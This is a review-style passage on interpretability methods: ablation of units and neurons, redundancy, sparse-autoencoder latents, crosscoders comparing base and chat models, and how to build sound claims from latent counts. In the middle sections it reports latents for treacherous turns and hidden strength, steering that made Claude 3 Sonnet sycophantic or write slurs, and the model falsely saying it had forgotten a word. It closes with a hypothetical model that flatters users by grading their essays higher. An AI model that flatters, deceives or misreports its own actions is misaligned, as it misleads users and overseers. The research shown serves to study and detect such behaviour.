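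These figures average the damage over all classes, which can hide a large effect on one class. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) therefore measured each class separately in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*. They removed a unit that responds to beds from an AlexNet that recognises 365 kinds of place. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms. With 365 equally common classes, a loss of 23 points on one class lowers overall accuracy by only 0.06 points. Removing a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points.

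For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points. Any damage looks specific when it is measured on the worst-hit of 365 classes, so Zhou and colleagues also removed random directions from the same layer. Removing a random direction usually lowered accuracy on the worst-hit class by less than removing a unit did. Removing more selective units also tended to do more damage to the worst-hit class, even though it did less damage overall.

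The two studies are compatible because a unit can matter for some classes and hardly matter for others, as a bed detector does for bedrooms and waterfalls. But a unit's label is only a rough guide to which classes will be harder to recognise without it. When Zhou and colleagues used the concepts each unit matched to predict which class would be affected most, they were right for about 39% of units, which is far better than guessing among 365 classes. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) also reports that some units matter for most classes, some for particular classes and some for none.

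Units can also drive what a network produces. In *Understanding the role of individual units in a deep neural network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) could add or remove objects in a network's generated pictures of scenes by switching small sets of its units on or off.

None of this shows that a network needs selective units to perform well. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) tests whether it does by changing how selective the units become during training, instead of removing selective units afterwards. Leavitt and Morcos added a term to the training loss that either rewards or penalises selectivity. According to Freiesleben's summary, penalising selectivity could even improve performance, while rewarding it made performance worse.

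The number of selective units may instead reflect how distinctive a class looks. *Under the Hood of Neural Networks* compares classes in three small image classifiers. In the network trained on clothing images, one class had more than twice as many selective units as another, and classes that were easier to tell apart in the images had more selective units. The other two networks did not show this correlation, but with only ten classes per network, the comparison could easily have missed a moderate one.

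### When other units compensate

Removing units one at a time can make an important concept look unimportant. Suppose two units each add 1 to the input of an output unit, which fires whenever its input exceeds 0.5. Removing either one leaves an input of 1, so the output unit still fires and neither unit seems to matter. Removing both leaves an input of 0, and the output unit stops firing.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, found something similar in Llama-2 7B. They looked for neurons that respond to a particular kind of fact, such as who runs a company, whatever the company. For each of 12 kinds of fact, they took the 3,000 most selective of about 836,000 neurons. Switching these off lowered accuracy for most kinds of fact, including on questions about people and companies they had not used to find the neurons. Switching off 3,000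 random neurons made little difference.

They then looked at 103 questions that the model answered correctly with the top 1,000 neurons switched off but incorrectly with all 3,000 off. Switching off only the additional 2,000 caused errors on only 25 of these questions, as expected if those neurons held the information. The model answered the other 78 correctly with either group switched off, but not with both. A researcher who tested the two groups separately would have concluded that neither was necessary for those 78 answers.

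The experiment also shows that the number of neurons can reveal little about how much a model depends on them. Liu and colleagues set the number at 3,000 for every kind of fact. Yet switching off just 50 neurons lowered accuracy at naming a star's constellation from 80% to 50%, while accuracy at naming people's occupations was still about 20% after they switched off 50,000. Liu and colleagues suggest that a kind of fact with fewer possible answers may depend on fewer neurons.

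Some facts might withstand ablation better than others partly because they appear more often in the training data. Liu and colleagues used a large public collection of text as a stand-in for Llama 2's training data, which Meta has not released. Facts that survived the removal of 3,000 neurons tended to appear in more documents than facts that did not. The difference was significant in the 13-billion-parameter model (*p* = 0.03) but not in the smaller one (*p* = 0.11). If the pattern is real, a small ablation effect could mean that the model learned a fact especially well.

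*Under the Hood of Neural Networks* reports a result with the same ambiguity. Removing random units from a digit classifier reduced accuracy most for class 7 and least for class 3. The paper suggests that the network may devote more capacity to class 7, but also that it may represent class 3 more redundantly. In the second case, class 3 could lose less accuracy even if it had more units than class 7.

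Redundancy also bears on an objection by Freiesleben, who notes that Network Dissection linked up to 37 units in one ResNet to airplanes. Removing a single unit usually has a fairly small effect, even on the class it affects most, so he thinks removing all 37 would probably make the network only slightly worse at detecting airplanes. He takes this as evidence against calling them airplane units. But small effects can add up, as Zhou and colleagues found in AlexNet when they removed, one after another, the units whose removal most reduced accuracy on a class. Accuracy on that class fell by an average of about 28 points after five units and more than 40 after ten, while removing random units changed almost nothing. Because they chose the units by their effect on accuracy rather than by their labels, the experiment doesn't settle what would happen with the 37 airplane units.

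Dropout can make compensation more likely, because a network trained with it may spread information over several units. When Zhou and colleagues applied dropout to AlexNet's last convolutional layer, removing any single unit there did much less damage to the class that unit affected most. The layer also had far fewer units that matched a concept, but overall accuracy was only about 2% lower.

The effect of turning units off also depends on what replaces their activations. Morcos and colleagues found that fixing units at their average activation harmed performance more than setting them to zero. An ablation result is easier to interpret if the researcher removes the units as a group, compares the effect with that of removing random groups of the same size, and reports the replacement values.

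### Latents for deception, power-seeking and slurs

Templeton and colleagues found latents in Claude 3 Sonnet for treacherous turns, for biding one's time while hiding one's strength, for secrecy and for slurs. A long list of such latents is not necessarily a sign of a dangerous or prejudiced model. Templeton and colleagues argue that their existence shouldn't be surprising and shouldn't by itself change anyone's view of how dangerous a model is. The training text contains many stories of betrayal, flatterers and killer robots, and a model that predicts such text well has to represent what happens in them.

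*Scaling Monosemanticity* distinguishes between knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying. Each requires a different test. A latent that responds to descriptions of a behaviour is evidence that the model represents that behaviour. Steering can show that the model is capable of it. Only the model's ordinary output shows whether it behaves that way.

One of their experiments shows that a model can represent a behaviour, and be capable of it, without showing it in a given response. Claude 3 Sonnet has a latent for sycophantic praise, but when a user claimed to have invented the saying "Stop and smell the roses", the unmodified model replied that the saying was old and well known. With the latent held at five times its highest observed activation, the model called the user an unmatched genius.

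Similarly, when Templeton and colleagues held a latent for hatred and slurs at 20 times its maximum, the model alternated between writing racist text and condemning itself for it. They note that this doesn't mean the model would normally say racist things, because the intervention forces it to do something it was trained to resist.

Steering also corrected a false answer. When asked to forget a word, the model replied, without any steering, that it had done so, although it cannot forget text that is still in its context. Increasing the activity of a latent for openness and honesty made it answer accurately. The researchers recognised the false statement from the model's output and used the latents only to investigate and change it.

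A model could also have many deception latents because it is good at recognising deception. A model that screens messages for fraud has to distinguish fake invoices, romance scams and forged bank warnings, and a more varied concept may take more latents. An honest fraud detector could therefore have more deception latents than a model that lies often but crudely.

Latents with alarming labels can contribute to safe behaviour. Templeton and colleagues examined how Claude 3 Sonnet refuses to explain how to make methamphetamine. The latent with the largest estimated contribution to the word "cannot" was a general harm latent, which responds to text about drugs, theft, slurs and violence. Removing it might make the model more willing to comply with the request. Templeton and colleagues also suggest that the model may use a latent for harmful AI when it explains that it was trained to be harmless.

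The same problem affects inferences about bias, because a count of latents that respond to discussions of gender imbalance in professions doesn't show whether a model stereotypes nurses or only recognises when others do. When Templeton and colleagues held one such latent at five times its maximum activation, the model completed a sentence about a nurse with "she" and explained that women have historically dominated the profession. Without the intervention, it offered completions with both "he" and "she".

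Even within a single text, the most active latents may not be the most influential. Templeton and colleagues had the model complete a sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. Only three of the ten most active latents were among the ten whose removal had the largest effect on the answer, "Sacramento". The latent for the Los Angeles Lakers was among the five most influential but was only the 70th most active. Templeton and colleagues call the example somewhat cherry-picked, so the proportions may differ for other prompts.

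### Personality neurons: moving a probe and moving the output

In *Psychological Concept Neurons*, Harada and Hamada (2026) directly compared internal effects with output. They studied how language models represent the Big Five, a standard set of personality traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, negative emotionality and open-mindedness. They gave Llama 3 8B the 60 statements of a personality questionnaire, each of which belongs to one trait, and asked it to name each statement's trait.

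For each trait, the researchers ranked neurons by how well their activations separated that trait's statements from the others, and selected the top 30%. They then set the target trait's neurons to the high end of their usual range and the neurons for the statement's true trait to the low end. If these neurons controlled how the model classified a statement, the model should then name the target trait.

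One measure of the effect was a linear probe trained to read the trait from the model's activations. Changing neurons in layer 16, where the probe worked best, made the probe output the target trait in up to about 80% of cases, and it seldom switched to a third trait. The other measure was the trait that the model itself named. The model named the target trait in at most about 50% of cases, even though the intervention now covered neurons in every layer. It also often named a trait that was neither the true one nor the target, most commonly extraversion.

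These two figures understate the gap because the interventions differed in size. When Harada and Hamada changed only the neurons in layer 16, as they had for the probe, the success rate for the model's own answers was close to zero. They suggest that processing elsewhere in the model counteracts the change. A researcher who looked only at the probe would greatly overestimate how much these neurons control the model's answers.

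The answers test whether the model can name the trait in "is outgoing, sociable", not whether it writes in an outgoing way. Sixty statements are also a small sample. Because the researchers set the number of neurons per trait, the experiment can't show whether a trait with more neurons has more influence. It does show that a set containing 30% of the relevant neurons can have a strong effect inside a model but a weak effect on its output.

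### Comparing the counts of two models

In the original Network Dissection study, networks with more concept-selective units tended to do better on a separate task, recognising human actions. Morcos and colleagues point out that this may only reflect the networks' size and depth, since selectivity increases in deeper layers. If 10% of units are selective in every network, a network with 2,000 units will have 200 selective units, and a network with 200 units will have 20.

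A model and its fine-tuned version have the same architecture, which removes that problem. Suppose a researcher wants to know which concepts a chat model gained when its developers trained it to hold conversations. Training a separate SAE on each model would not be a good way to find out, because many latents change with the random seed. A *crosscoder* instead learns one shared dictionary for both models. Each latent *j* has a single activation $f_j$ on a given text, but two directions, one for each model:

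$$\tilde{h}^{\text{base}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{base}} + b^{\text{base}}, \qquad \tilde{h}^{\text{chat}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}} + b^{\text{chat}}$$

If a latent's direction has a length of zero in the base model, the latent contributes only to the chat model. It looks like a concept that fine-tuning added. Researchers measure this with a score that runs from 0 (only in the base model) to 1 (only in the chat model):

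$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert - \lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert}{\max\left(\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert, \lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert\right)}\right)$$

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, trained crosscoders on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. They counted a latent as "chat-only" if its score was at least 0.9. A standard crosscoder had 3,176 such latents, but most of them represented something also present in the base model.

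The cause is the penalty that keeps activity low. A standard crosscoder adds the following term to its reconstruction error, with λ setting its strength:

$$\lambda \sum_j f_j \left(\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert + \lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert\right)$$

This can go wrong in two ways. In *complete shrinkage*, the penalty removes a latent's weak contribution to the base model. Suppose a concept adds 1 to the chat model's activations along some direction but only 0.1 to the base model's, λ is 0.2, and the latent's activation is 1. Including the concept in the base model's reconstruction would remove a squared error of 0.1² = 0.01 but add a penalty of 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, so the crosscoder leaves it out. In the chat model, including the concept removes a squared error of 1 and adds a penalty of only 0.2, so it stays. The latent then has a score of 1, although the concept exists in both models.

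In *latent decoupling*, the crosscoder reconstructs the concept in the base model, but with other latents. In the simplest case, the concept is equally strong in both models, and the crosscoder can represent it with one shared latent or with two latents, one for each model. If the two latents always have the same activation, the penalty doesn't favour the shared latent, because it adds up the lengths of the two directions either way. With two latents, it seems as if the base model lost one concept and the chat model gained another. Minder and colleagues found pairs of chat-only and base-only latents with identical directions.

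To detect shrinkage and decoupling, they calculated how much of a chat-only latent's contribution they could find in the base model. They found the β for which $\beta f_j d_j^{\text{chat}}$ best fits the base model's activations, where $f_j$ is the latent's activation and $d_j^{\text{chat}}$ is its direction in the chat model. They then divided this β by the β fitted to the chat model's activations. A ratio near 0 means the latent is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both. They also calculated the ratio separately for the part of the activations that the crosscoder reconstructs and the part it misses. A high ratio in the missing part suggests shrinkage, and a high ratio in the reconstructed part suggests decoupling.

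To fix this, they replaced the penalty with a limit on how many latents can be active. The new method, BatchTopK, keeps only the most active latents across a batch of texts, here an average of 100 at a time. It doesn't penalise the length of a direction, so it doesn't push weak directions to zero. A single shared latent is also now more efficient than two separate ones, because it takes up only one of the limited places.

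The BatchTopK crosscoder had fewer chat-only latents than the standard crosscoder, but most of them were genuinely specific to the chat model. Among the 3,176 highest-scoring latents in each crosscoder, BatchTopK also had more genuine ones at every threshold Minder and colleagues tried. The standard crosscoder's larger count therefore came with fewer new concepts.

They also tested whether the latents affect what the model writes. They added the chat-only contributions of selected latents to the base model's activations, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how far the resulting predictions still were from the chat model's own. Near the start of an answer, the higher-scoring half of the BatchTopK latents reduced this gap by 50%, and the other half reduced it by 6%. In the standard crosscoder, the higher-scoring half did no better than the other half,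 and sometimes did worse.

When they used every latent, the two crosscoders performed almost identically, even though one had many more apparently new latents than the other. Both reduced the gap in behaviour by 78% near the start of an answer and by 59% over the whole answer.

The genuine chat-only latents include some that respond when a user states something false, asks the model about its own feelings, or makes a request it should refuse. But about 40% respond mainly to the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. Using the chat model's activations only at those markers reduced the gap at least as much as the top half of the latents did. So a change in how the model processes a few markers can account for many of the new latents.

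Even with the fix, Minder and colleagues can't tell whether a concept is one the model learned during fine-tuning or an old one that now becomes active on different text. They also mainly examined the middle layers of small models. A chat-only latent for refusal is good evidence that the two versions differ, but not that the base model had no concept of refusal.

### From a count to a sound claim

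To see how these tests work together, suppose a researcher finds 12 latents for flattery and 3 for criticism in a chat model, and suspects that the model flatters its users.

The researcher first repeats the count on new texts to remove latents that had passed by luck, and 10 flattery latents and 3 criticism latents pass again. The researcher then runs the whole procedure, including training an SAE, on a copy of the model with random weights, and finds 2 latents for each concept. If this control had also found 10 for flattery, words such as "brilliant" in the test texts could have produced the original count without the model having learned anything about flattery.

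Then the researcher trains dictionaries a quarter as wide and four times as wide, using several seeds for each width. The smaller ones typically have 4 latents for flattery and 2 for criticism, and the larger ones have 25 and 31. Flattery has latents at every width, so finding them doesn't depend on one particular dictionary. But the larger dictionaries have more latents for criticism than for flattery, so the researcher has to give up the claim that the model devotes more to flattery.

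To find out whether the model uses the flattery latents or they merely respond to flattery, the researcher switches them all off together, since removing them one at a time could hide their effect. In stories where one character flatters another, the average probability of the next flattering word falls from 40% to 15%. Switching off an equal number of random latents with similar activity lowers it only to 38%, so general damage to the model can't explain the drop. The model evidently uses these latents to write flattery, but any model that writes good dialogue might do the same.

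The last step is to test the suspected behaviour itself. The model grades 500 essays out of 10 twice, once with the user claiming to have written the essay and once with it presented as a stranger's. Grades average 1.2 points higher when the user claims to be the author. The essays are identical, so their quality can't be the reason. Switching off the flattery latents reduces the difference to 0.3 points and hardly changes the grades for strangers' essays. Switching off random latents leaves the difference at 1.2 points.

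The researcher can now claim that the model grades users' own essays too generously compared with other people's, and that the flattery latents cause much of the difference. Neither claim depends on whether there were 4, 12 or 25 latents. If the grades had been equal, the same latents would have shown only that the model can represent and write flattery.
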